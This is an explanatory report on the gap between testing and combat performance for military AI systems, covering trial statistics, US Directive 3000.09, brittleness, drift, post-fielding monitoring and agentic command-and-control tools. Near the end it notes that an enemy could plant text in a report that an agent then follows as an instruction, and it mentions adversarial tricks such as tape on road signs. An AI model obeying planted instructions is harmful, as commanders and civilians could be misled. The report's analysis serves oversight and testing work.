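# The testing, verification and validation gap for military AI systems

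## What must be shown before a weapon is fielded

The testing gap for a military AI system is the difference between what tests can show about it and what an armed force must know to field it responsibly. Every weapon has such a gap, because tests cannot fully reproduce war. The gap is wider for learning-enabled systems, whose behaviour comes wholly or partly from a model trained on data, whether or not the model keeps learning in service.

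Verification means checking that a system, as built, meets its specification. Validation means checking that it does what its users need in its intended conditions. A radio that fully meets a bad specification passes verification but fails validation. Both rely on test and evaluation (T&E), in which testers gather data on how a system behaves under stated conditions and judge the data against stated criteria. In developmental testing, engineers from the programme and its contractor look for faults while they can still change the design. In operational testing, ordinary troops use a near-final system in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. In the United States, an independent Pentagon office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), judges the operational tests of major programmes.

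### One system through the stages

An armed drone might carry a camera and a neural network that finds enemy armoured vehicles and marks them on the operator's screen. A much simplified specification, with invented numbers, might require the drone to detect 90 per cent of the tanks in view by day at up to three kilometres, and to mark a civilian vehicle as a target less than once in 1,000 sightings.

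Verification starts in the laboratory. Engineers review the code, time the processor, and confirm that the weapon stays locked until the operator's command arrives. They then run the neural network on labelled images not used in its training and count the hits and false alarms. If it finds, say, 93 per cent of the tanks, it meets the specification on those images.

The system may still fail validation. Drone crews might point out that the enemy now moves its guns on ordinary lorries, which the specification doesn't cover, or that marking a tank two seconds after it has reached the trees is no use to them.

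In developmental testing, engineers fly the drone over real vehicles at a range, varying height, sun angle and camouflage. If they find, for example, that the network misses half the tanks when evening shadows are long, they add evening images to the training set, retrain the network and fly again. In the operational test, a regular unit flies the drone against an opposing force that has decoys, smoke and jammers. The results now depend on the crew as well as the drone, because a crew that has seen forty false alarms in a morning may ignore the next mark even if it is a real tank.

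### The inference from test to war

None of these stages observes the thing a commander most wants to know, which is how the drone will behave next year in somebody else's country. Testers sample some conditions, judge the results against a specification, and argue that the fielded system will behave alike. An assurance case sets that reasoning out as a claim about a system, the evidence for it, and the argument that connects the two. For the drone it might run like this:

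- **Claim.** Flown by trained crews, by day, over farmland, the drone will mark a civilian vehicle as a target less than once in 1,000 sightings.
- **Evidence.** In trials it saw civilian vehicles 3,000 times and marked none of them.
- **Argument.** The trial sightings resemble those the drone will meet in service, the testers scored them correctly, and the drone in service is the drone they tested.

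If the true error rate is *p* and the sightings are independent, the chance of *n* sightings in a row without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives an upper limit for *p* of about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. So 3,000 sightings without an error support a claim that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, while 300 support only a claim that it is below 1 in 100. One error among the 3,000 raises the limit to about 1 in 630, which is too high to support the 1-in-1,000 claim.

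But the calculation covers only the kind of sighting that the trials sampled. Any claim beyond that depends on the argument, which is sound only if four conditions are met.

A test needs a specification to judge the results against and a way to tell right output from wrong, which software testers call an oracle. Testers on a range know the right answer because they parked the vehicles themselves, but two analysts watching combat video may disagree about what a blurred shape was. The test conditions must also represent the conditions of use, especially if the system is brittle, meaning that its performance falls sharply when conditions differ from those of training and testing. Finally, the system has to stay the same. Non-determinism (different behaviour on repeated runs under what testers treat as the same conditions) weakens that assumption during the test itself, and drift (a change in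 the system or its surroundings after fielding) weakens it later.

### What training on data changes

In conventional software, a person writes the rules explicitly. If a drone must not fire beyond three kilometres, a line of code compares the range with that limit, and a reviewer can trace that line back to the requirement. Reading the code and testing just inside and just outside the limit give good grounds for believing that the rule also holds at ranges that were not tested.

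No one writes the rules a trained network uses to recognise a tank, so there is no line-by-line specification to verify. Engineers choose the network's structure, the example images and the measure of error, and the training process then adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the outputs match the labels. Engineers can still verify the code around the network, the training procedure and the overall score. "Detect 90 per cent of tanks" is a real requirement, but it applies to a total over many images and does not specify which tanks the network may miss. In practice the labelled images serve as much of the specification, so if they include no tanks in snow, the network's behaviour in that case is unspecified. Reviewers cannot work out how the network will handle untested cases by reading its weights. A correct answer on one image is weaker evidence about the next image than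 a correct result from a conventional range check is about the next range.

Specialists had identified this difficulty by 2017, when Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey of autonomous functions in existing weapons. The fielded weapons they studied recognised targets mostly by matching sensor readings to signatures that engineers had defined in advance, and machine learning for targeting was still largely experimental. Boulanin and Verbruggen described neural networks as black boxes, whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose internal process is hard to understand. They counted verification and validation among the main technical obstacles to greater autonomy, especially for a system that keeps learning in service, because its behaviour can change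 after testing. The verification problem remains, although the survey's account of the technology is now out of date.

### The testing rules in Directive 3000.09

In 2012 the United States became the first country to publish a detailed policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09 (Human Rights Watch, 2023). Its latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapon systems, which once activated can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It excludes cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. The directive therefore covers the imagined network on an armed drone but not on an unarmed scout, even if artillery fires based on the scout's reports.

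The testing rules in Section 3 apply whatever acquisition route a weapon takes. Developers must put hardware and software through "rigorous" verification and validation and realistic developmental and operational testing, and must analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". They must also test repeatedly against cyber attack. For AI, testing must also "verify and validate that the AI is robust according to design requirements" and confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the autonomy algorithms on new input data.

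Of the four things an assurance case needs, these rules are firmest on representative conditions. The weapon must work as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", a demanding standard for any test range. The rules are weakest on the specification. Robustness "according to design requirements" can be tested only if those requirements are precise enough. The directive makes one under secretary responsible for overseeing "concrete, testable requirements for all non-AI elements" of a weapon. For the AI elements, the nearest equivalent is a duty to write testable requirements for the department's AI ethical principles and responsible AI strategy. The directive also sets no error rate, number of trials or level of confidence, so officials decide case by case how much evidence is enough. A single figure for every weapon would make little sense,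 since a ship's last-ditch missile defence and a drone over a town can tolerate very different errors.

Section 3 also covers changes made after initial operational testing. The owning service must collect data as DOT&E directs and put further changes through "appropriate" verification, validation and testing, to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded. A new or revised "operating state" calls for additional tests, and a change in how the system moves between states may call for a new operational test of the whole system. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) summarises this as a requirement to test again after any change of operating state, including one due to machine learning. The directive is looser, because DOT&E decides when the duty applies. The term "operating state" also suits software with distinct modes, such as search, track and engage.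 Retraining the drone's network could leave those modes unchanged and still alter what the drone takes for a tank, in which case only the general clause on "further changes" would apply.

### Reviews, exemptions and the waiver

The imagined drone is semi-autonomous as long as the operator chooses each vehicle to attack, so it needs the testing but no special approval. If a software update lets it attack on its own, it needs two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding. The directive defines fielding as operational use, which excludes tests, exercises and experiments.

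| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Testing | Plans exist to establish reliability, effectiveness and suitability under realistic conditions | Tests assess performance under realistic conditions and have shown that developers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour |
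| Human role | The design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment", a disputed phrase | Interfaces, doctrine and training have demonstrably allowed it |
| Monitoring | No requirement at this stage | A regime is in place to detect changes in environment, data inputs and use |
| Law | Preliminary legal review complete | Legal review complete |

An approved weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from what the officials approved.

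Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior reviews but must still undergo the Section 3 tests. The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons, as well as operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed uncrewed vehicles by engaging materiel targets (equipment, not people). They also cover weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel.

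The deputy secretary of defense may waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need." The waiver does not apply to Section 3, so the duty to test formally remains, but three senior officials no longer have to confirm that the testing happened. Under the earlier version, the waiver could not extend to the legal review (Congressional Research Service, 2020). The 2023 waiver clause has no such exception, although a separate paragraph still requires the services to carry out legal reviews.

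Treaty law requires a similar legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol and reviews weapons under its own rules. Both kinds of review depend on test results. The law forbids, for example, weapons that their users cannot direct at a specific military objective. To apply that rule to the drone, the reviewer needs to know how often, and in what surroundings, it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. If all the trials took place in open desert, the reviewer has grounds to approve the drone for open desert but can only guess how it would perform in a town. Retraining the network reopens the question, because the recorded error rates are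 those of the old network.

It is unclear how often the senior reviews have taken place. Human Rights Watch cited a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed a review, and an official who declined in January 2023 to discuss individual weapons. Congress has since required annual reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, reproduced in AGORA, requires the secretary of defense to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver under the directive or a successor to it. The notice must give the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. It must be unclassified but may carry a classified annex.

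### From the 2012 text to the 2026 rewrite

*DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the Pentagon's own news report on the 2023 version, described the core of the directive as unchanged. Human Rights Watch broadly agreed but objected to several edits. The 2012 text had procedures to "ensure" that systems were robust enough to minimise failures. The 2023 text instead has measures that provide "sufficient confidence" of this, a phrase it uses six times and the original never used, though "ensure" still appears at the head of Section 3. Human Rights Watch considers the new wording weaker. It is a weaker promise, but it describes testing more accurately, since no finite set of trials can guarantee how a system will perform in war. The main problem is that the directive never defines "sufficient". The revision also added limits on the geographic area of an engagement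 and a rule that substantially modified weapons need a new review.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive again within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). One aim of the memorandum is to assure that fielded systems are "robust, steerable, controllable", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A summary in Small Wars Journal (2026) says the directive is being rewritten to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. It is unclear from these aims what would happen to the testing clauses. In a letter to the defense secretary on 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego asked whether such a short schedule left enough time to analyse the risks, and warned that weaker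 safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm.

The 90 days ran out on 3 September. No new directive had appeared publicly by 5 December 2026, so any new testing clauses are unknown. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a directive without releasing it. If it issued one, the law requires it to notify the defence committees within 30 days and explain what changed and why, but does not require it to tell the public.

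## Why a passed test may not predict behaviour in combat

A passed test helps predict a system's behaviour in combat only if the system would behave the same way again and combat resembles the test. Learning-enabled systems can fail to meet either condition.

### When the same test gives different results

Suppose the imagined drone flies the same route over the same parked tank twice and marks it only once. Deliberate randomness in the software could cause this, although an image-recognition network like the drone's normally has no random step. A large language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and usually draws one at random, so the same question can bring different answers. *Benchmark II* (Afina and Mannsperger, 2026), a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), argues that such models need different governance from optimisation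 algorithms that have run reliably for decades.

Timing and hardware can also change the result. Computers round off fractions, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. A graphics processor splits a network's sums among many parallel units, and the order in which they finish can vary from run to run. The difference is tiny, but it can change which label the network chooses when two are nearly tied. A busy processor may also drop a video frame.

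The physical environment is the hardest cause of differences between test runs to remove. Between one flight and the next, the sun moves and the camera shakes differently, so the network receives different input even when the testers have recorded the same conditions. With many trained models, small differences of this kind can change the output sharply. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls the result "practical irreproducibility", because testers may be unable to recreate the exact input that caused a failure.

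Engineers can make a trained network deterministic by switching off random sampling and making the processor add in a fixed order, though this slows it down. The network then returns the same answer every time for the same recorded image, so running it 1,000 times on one recording gives no more evidence than running it once. Its testers may still have no idea what it will do with an image they haven't tried. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define predictability as the degree to which one can say what an AI system will do, whether or not the outcome is correct. By that definition, a network that always fails in fog is predictable in fog, and a deterministic network can be unpredictable on unfamiliar images.

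### How many trials are enough

When results vary from run to run, a single pass or failure means little. Suppose a fault appears in one flight out of 20. Engineers change the code to fix it, and the next flight is clean. Even if the change did nothing, that flight had a 95 per cent chance of being clean. The engineers would need 59 clean flights in a row before the chance of getting that result with an ineffective fix fell below 5 per cent. Testers therefore have to estimate a failure rate.

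Under the 3/*n* limit, the drone needs 3,000 sightings without an error to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000. Those sightings cover only one set of conditions, and the number required rises quickly as more conditions are added.

| Claim about the failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence | Trials needed, all without a failure |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000, in one kind of conditions | 3,000 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 in each of ten kinds, with 95 per cent confidence for each | 30,000 |
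| Below 1 in 1,000 in all ten kinds, with 95 per cent confidence in the whole set | 53,000 |

The last total is higher because, if each of ten separate conclusions has a 5 per cent risk of error, the risk that at least one is wrong is about 40 per cent. Ten is also a small number of conditions, since three levels of light, four terrains, three kinds of weather and the presence or absence of camouflage make 72 combinations.

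Live testing can't come close to these totals. Testers who fire 20 missiles without a failure can claim only that the failure rate is below about 14 per cent. Drones are cheaper to fly, but 100 sorties with 20 vehicles in view on each yield only 2,000 sightings, a fifteenth of the 30,000. Even that figure overstates the evidence, because sightings on one sortie share the same light, haze and crew. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the usual correction for clustered samples divides 2,000 by 2.9, which leaves the equivalent of about 690 independent sightings. Testers can run a network on 30,000 stored images overnight, but the value of the result then depends on how well the images represent combat.

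Testers of conventional weapons need far fewer trials because they can interpolate. If an aircraft flies well at 10,000 and 20,000 feet, engineers can reasonably expect it to fly well at 15,000. They also know from physics where to expect trouble, such as near the speed of sound. Standard methods of designing experiments assume that performance changes smoothly between tested points. The Department of Defense guidebook explains that many trained models break this assumption, so these methods tend to overestimate how predictable the models are. Unacceptable results may be scattered throughout the range of conditions, and testers usually have no theory for predicting where they will occur.

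More trials would not settle what counts as a failure. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the US Air Force, called it a "fundamental and persistent challenge" to know what requirements to test AI systems against.

### How brittleness escapes the average

During training, a network can learn any pattern that helps it predict the label, even one unrelated to the object. If every picture of a tank comes from one sandy range and every picture of a lorry from a road, sand predicts "tank" as well as a turret does. Engineers then test the network on images they held back from training, but those come from the same collection and have the same backgrounds, so the network passes. It may still fail to recognise a tank in a wet forest. The proportions of the training set can also cause errors. The Department of Defense guidebook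 gives the example of a model that detects giraffes in pictures that contain none, because its training set contained too many giraffes.

An average score can hide such failures. The guidebook gives the extreme example of a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which would be 99.99999 per cent accurate but useless. A subtler problem arises when the mix of objects changes. Suppose a drone finds 90 per cent of tanks and wrongly marks one in every 1,000 civilian vehicles as a tank. On a test range with 500 tanks and 500 lorries, it would mark about 450 tanks and probably at most one lorry. In a district with 10 tanks and 10,000 civilian vehicles, it would mark about nine tanks and ten civilian vehicles. More than half of the vehicles it marked would then be civilian, even though its error rates were the same.

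The error rates usually change too. Suppose a system succeeds in 99 per cent of encounters under tested conditions and 60 per cent under untested ones, and that a fifth of its encounters in war are of the untested kind. Its overall success rate is 0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 60 = 91.2 per cent. The failure rate rises from 1 per cent to 8.8 per cent, and about nine in ten failures occur under untested conditions. The testers have measured only the 99 per cent success rate, and the enemy can influence how many encounters are unfamiliar to the system. If half of them are, the failure rate rises to 20.5 per cent.

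War exposes systems to unfamiliar conditions. Shelling changes the terrain, dust and blast damage sensors, and units move to places where nobody has collected images. Opponents also try to deceive the systems. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes civilian experiments in which researchers used tape to make a Tesla misread a 35 mph sign as 85, and put a paper label on an apple to make a recognition algorithm identify it as an iPod. An attacker can gain from such tricks without disabling a system. Afina and Mannsperger point out that a few induced errors may make commanders hesitate, and that a false detection can spread through allied intelligence networks before anyone notices it.

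Self-driving cars have crashed even without an enemy trying to make them fail. *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) cites an analysis of crash reports from San Francisco, where most of the development and deployment of such cars has taken place. Missed detections were one of the four general kinds of crash. The cars had the advantage of heavy use in one city, and few weapons will have that advantage in the places where they are used in combat.

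### Military results on record

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described an experiment with a target-recognition program. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program performed well when the Air Force gave it data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Its accuracy was "maybe about 25 percent", but its stated confidence was 90 per cent. Simpson blamed the training data.

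The account gives neither the number of images nor an exact score for the original conditions, so the size of the fall is uncertain. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles also changed together, so it is impossible to tell which change caused the fall. Even so, the gap between 25 and 90 is too wide to be explained by loose reporting, and it is more worrying than the fall itself. If a program's confidence fell whenever conditions became unfamiliar, operators could use the drop as a warning. But a typical recognition network computes its confidence from the same features as its label. The score reflects how much better one label fits than the alternatives, not how unfamiliar the image is.

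An overall accuracy figure can mislead a commander about how well a system will work in poor conditions. Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017, uses AI to find objects in drone and satellite imagery. Military Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reported that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. The field moves quickly, so these figures shouldn't be taken as Maven's performance in 2026.

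A test can also lack the clear right answer that a parked tank provides. In DASH 2, a 2025 Air Force experiment near Nellis air base, software proposed which aircraft and weapons to use against a target. *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that the software produced a plan in 10 seconds, compared with 16 minutes for a human, but Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The Air Force's own report, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025), was more positive. Speed is easy to measure, but experts have to judge whether a plan would have worked.

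### "Known unknowns" and the black box

*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a UNIDIR report, explains why such failures are hard to foresee. An autonomous system acts on data it collects as it operates, and to perform as it did in testing, it needs those data to be complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data used in its development. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) lists the most common problems as incomplete data, low-quality data, false data, and a mismatch between development and deployment. The imagined drone could face all four in one morning if smoke hides half a tank, mud covers part of the lens, the enemy sets out an inflatable decoy, and the snow-covered ground looks nothing like the test range.

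Holland Michel concludes from this that some failures are both inevitable and impossible to anticipate. A force can be sure that its system will fail somewhere without knowing where. Crews can watch for an error that trials revealed, such as a camera confusing trees with people, but they have no particular reason to doubt the screen if the error never appeared in trials.

An earlier UNIDIR study, *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), examined predictability and understandability, two terms central to the debate on autonomous weapons. *Mystery Machines* (2020), UNIDIR's press release for the study, cited "significant ambiguity" about their meaning. UNIDIR (2021) explains in plain terms that a predictable system does what people expect, and an understandable one does it for reasons they can follow. Spazian and colleagues stress that neither quality is fixed or universally measurable, since both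 depend on the surroundings and on how well the people involved know the system. A test report therefore can't certify a drone as predictable for every crew and setting, because a drone that behaves as its engineers expect over farmland may surprise a new crew over a town.

If testers knew that the drone's network relied on the shape of a turret, they could guess without a trial that a water tank on a lorry might fool it. Such knowledge would help them predict some of the network's behaviour between test points, as aircraft engineers do using physics. Techniques for explaining a network's outputs sometimes provide this insight, but not reliably enough to replace trials.

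### What the partial remedies can show

Afina and Mannsperger divide technical validation into reliability testing (whether the system meets its claimed performance), robustness testing (whether it copes with inputs unlike its training data) and security testing (whether it resists deliberate attack). Each needs its own methods and expertise, and a programme that does only one provides partial assurance. Testers can use several methods beyond live trials, but all of them are better at finding faults than at showing that none remain.

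Simulation lets testers run thousands of cases, including ones too dangerous to stage, but testers must also validate the simulation. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, the most faithful kind runs the weapon's actual software in real time on realistic sensor inputs, and a simulation that doesn't run the real software on the intended processors may miss important failures. The simulated world also has to contain whatever the real neural network responds to, including details that people leave out because they don't notice them. Testers check a simulation against live trials, but they want it mainly for conditions that live trials can't reproduce. The guidebook acknowledges that existing methods cannot validate a simulation where live data are absent and the system's behaviour may be highly non-linear.

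A clean record in simulation is only limited evidence that a drone will work in the real world. If the drone marks a simulated hay wagon as a tank, testers can park a real hay wagon on the range and see whether it makes the same mistake. But even a million correct results on simulated wagons don't show that it will handle a real one correctly.

Synthetic data, meaning artificial data that imitate real data, raise a similar difficulty. Developers can easily collect images of pedestrians but have few of Russian or Chinese missile launchers. UNIDIR's *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* notes growing interest from defence organisations for this reason. In a later seminar announcement, UNIDIR warned that synthetic data are "no panacea" and can worsen the problems they are meant to solve. If the same software generates both the training and test images,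 and gives every launcher slightly wrong wheels, the network can learn that error and still pass the test. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, recommends that test data come from conditions as close as possible to deployment, ideally from the real world.

In adversarial testing, testers search for inputs that make the system fail. Automated tools use the result of each test to choose the next, so they can find faults that lie between the test points of an ordinary plan. This is the best of these methods for exposing worst-case behaviour. But testers can't calculate a failure rate from the failures they find, because they chose inputs to cause failures instead of sampling the conditions of use. If they find no failures, they may have searched poorly, or the enemy may be more inventive than they were.

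Formal methods use mathematics to prove that software has a stated property. They work well on the conventional code around a neural network, for example to prove that a weapon cannot fire without the operator's command. For the network itself, engineers might prove that no change of less than 1 per cent in any pixel will change the label it gives a particular image. Size has been one obstacle to such proofs. The Department of Defense guidebook cites a tool that in 2018 verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, which is orders of magnitude smaller than a large language model. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while the network runs on rounded numbers.

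Better tools can reduce those obstacles, but somebody still has to state the property to be proved. A person would understand the instruction "never mark an ambulance as a target", but proving that a network never does so would require defining, in terms of pixels, every image that shows an ambulance. That definition could itself be used to recognise ambulances, leaving little need for the network.

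### Soldiers and ordinary weapons also fail

A fair reply is that armies have always fielded weapons after testing samples of them, and that soldiers, who also misidentify targets, are tested on only a few ranges. No weapon or soldier could meet a standard that required proof of never making an error. It makes more sense to compare an AI system with whatever it would replace, in the same conditions. If a network makes fewer errors than tired gunners at night, there is a good case for using it even if nobody can fully explain how it works.

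That comparison still requires evidence from the conditions of use. Commanders know from long experience how people's performance declines with fatigue, fear and darkness. A gunner who trained in the desert can usually recognise a tank in snow, but a network may lose that ability abruptly while its confidence stays high, as Simpson's program did.

Drones that run identical networks can also all fail at once. Suppose 100 gunners each have an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious error on any day. On average one of them errs each day, and ten almost never err on the same day. Now suppose 100 drones run the same network, and on one day in 100 the light conditions cause them all to err. The average is still one error a day, but the whole fleet fails on one day and no drone fails on the other 99. An enemy who finds a decoy that fools one drone can use it against all the others until somebody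 retrains the network.

Conventional weapons can share faults too, as when a bad batch of fuzes spoils a whole stockpile. Identical copies are also easier to test and fix. A trial of one drone is evidence about every drone with the same software and sensors, whereas one gunner's test score is little evidence about the next gunner, and one good correction can repair every copy. But sending ten drones instead of one gives little protection against a fault that all ten share. Afina and Mannsperger also warn that when systems from different developers work together, their combined behaviour may not follow reliably from how each behaves alone.

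A force can narrow the gap by making more limited claims about what a system can do. Spazian and colleagues judged in 2021 that weapons able to carry out every step of a mission autonomously were probably not feasible, desirable or lawful, but that limited autonomy for specific tasks under specific conditions could be feasible and lawful. The technology has since advanced, but narrow claims still need less testing to support. They hold only as long as someone keeps the system to the conditions that the trials covered and notices when those conditions change.

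## Change after fielding, and the capacity to keep testing

Test results describe a system as it was when it was tested. After fielding, they can go out of date because the surroundings change, because engineers update the model, or because the system builds up a memory. Someone then has to notice the change and order a retest.

### How test evidence goes out of date

The surroundings can change while the model stays the same. Suppose the imagined drone passed its trials in summer and is still flying in January, when snow covers the fields and the enemy hangs white netting over its tanks. Its error rates are no longer the ones the testers measured. A commander could order a retest for each new season or region, or when the camera images begin to differ statistically from those in the trials. The need for a retest is easy to miss because nobody has modified the drone, so no engineer files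 a change request. The enemy also has good reason to hide changes in its methods, and a gradual change may never trigger an alarm.

An update to the model is easier to spot, since a new version has a release date. But someone still has to decide how much retesting it needs, and overall accuracy is a poor guide. Suppose engineers retrain the network on snowy images and its accuracy on 10,000 test images rises from 93 to 95 per cent. The retrained network could have corrected 200 errors and made no new ones, or corrected 500 and made 300 new ones, many of them on images of ambulances.

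The rules give programme managers little help with that decision. Directive 3000.09 leaves it unclear whether retraining creates a new "operating state". In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) traced a hypothetical AI programme through the planning stage of the software acquisition pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software. They found that direction on when to retrain a model and how to manage drift was weak or absent, although supplementary guidance filled some of the gaps. This was a paper exercise, and real programme offices may do more than the rules require.

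Changes in a system's memory are the hardest to notice. An agentic system pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own sources and tools and often keeping a memory, so what it stored last month can alter what it does today. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that tracks ships and aircraft around a naval task group. At each change of watch, it passes on its own inferences mixed with real observations, and the relieving officer can't tell them apart. The software and its version number have not changed, so current practice would not trigger a retest. Freezing the memory would preserve the tested configuration, but it would also remove the continuity between watches that made the system useful. A navy could instead retest after a fixed time, or when the system's behaviour has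 moved a set distance from a baseline, provided that baseline was recorded.

### How long a monitor takes to notice

Monitoring could supply some of the missing signals, but it is slow. Suppose the drone's marks were right 95 per cent of the time in trials, and in the field the figure has fallen to 90. The testers will accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and want an 80 per cent chance of catching the fall. For a one-sided test, the usual approximation gives the number of outcomes they need:

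*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.84 × √(0.90 × 0.10)) ÷ (0.95 − 0.90)]² ≈ 150

The figures 1.645 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detection. In 150 marked outcomes, the testers would expect seven or eight errors at the old rate and 15 at the new one, so they would set the alarm at about 12. Detecting a fall to 80 per cent accuracy would take about 25 outcomes, but detecting a fall to 93 per cent would take more than 800.

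These must be outcomes for which somebody knows the correct answer, which is rare in combat. A strike may destroy the evidence, and the wreck often lies on ground the enemy holds. The crew's agreement with a mark shows only that a person looking at the same blurred picture reached the same conclusion. Tanks that the drone failed to mark usually leave no record. Investigators check a biased sample of cases, because they tend to go where civilian deaths have been reported or where friendly troops happen to pass.

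If the force can confirm whether a mark was correct in one case in 20, it needs 3,000 marks to collect 150 known outcomes. At 100 marks a day across the whole fleet, that takes a month, during which the drones make about 300 errors instead of 150. If the check is repeated every month and has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 46 per cent. A commander who has already grounded the fleet because of a false alarm may hesitate to do it again.

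Software can instead compare the brightness, angle and scenery of incoming images with those from the trials and give a warning when they differ. This doesn't require knowing the correct answers. But it can give false alarms, because unfamiliar images don't always cause errors, and it can miss a good decoy, which looks like a familiar tank. The network's own confidence is also an unreliable sign of error, as the Air Force's targeting experiment showed.

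### Agentic systems and the assumptions behind testing

These problems became more urgent in June 2026, when the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, launched Agent Network. The department's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, says the network's AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options within seconds. It also says the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", but gives no criteria for the tests. Directive 3000.09 excludes systems that are not weapons, so its testing rules probably don't cover software that only proposes options.

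Other Pentagon offices are also starting to use agents, and some let staff build their own. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), an unnamed defence intelligence security official who does not work directly on Agent Network discussed the enthusiasm for agents and acknowledged that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge.

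Richard and colleagues asked whether existing test methods can support promises like the one made for Agent Network. They screened 26 public documents, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, extracted 240 testing practices, and worked out which assumptions about the system under test each practice depends on. They also interviewed a dozen specialists in military testing, procurement, AI evaluation and policy, recruited through personal contacts. They identified eight assumptions, in four groups, and argue that agentic systems weaken all eight.

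| Group | What testers assume |
|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can divide the system's possible behaviour into classes; they know its inputs in advance; the tools and platforms it connects to are a fixed list |
| Stability | Repeated trials sample one stable process; results stay valid until someone declares a change; the objective stays the same |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole |
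| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has the awareness, authority and time to stop it |

One of the paper's five scenarios involves a planning assistant. Commanders give it a campaign objective, and it drafts courses of action over many sessions. It retains earlier drafts and adjusts its priorities as the enemy moves or the weather changes. It also delegates the modeling of supplies, strikes and intelligence collection to three subagents.

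Such a planner is hard to specify because it devises its actions as it runs. Testers normally group situations that should produce the same kind of behaviour and test a sample from each group. But two actions that look alike can have very different consequences. Richard and colleagues illustrate this with a related system that reassigns units. It might move a maintenance unit between support areas, or take away the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who put both in the class "reassign a unit" might sample only the harmless one. Testers also lose control of the inputs if an agent chooses which reports to read. An enemy could plant text in a report that the model then follows as an instruction.

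The planner's results are unstable too. Two staffs could give it the same objective and data and get different plans, even if neither made a mistake, because each step starts from the result of the one before. Although a commander can judge a single plan on its merits, evaluating the planner requires running it many times and measuring how much the plans vary. It can also be hard to tell good behaviour from bad. If the planner lowers the priority of capturing a port, the change may be a sound response to new intelligence or an error in interpreting the commander's intent, and the plan could look the same in both cases.

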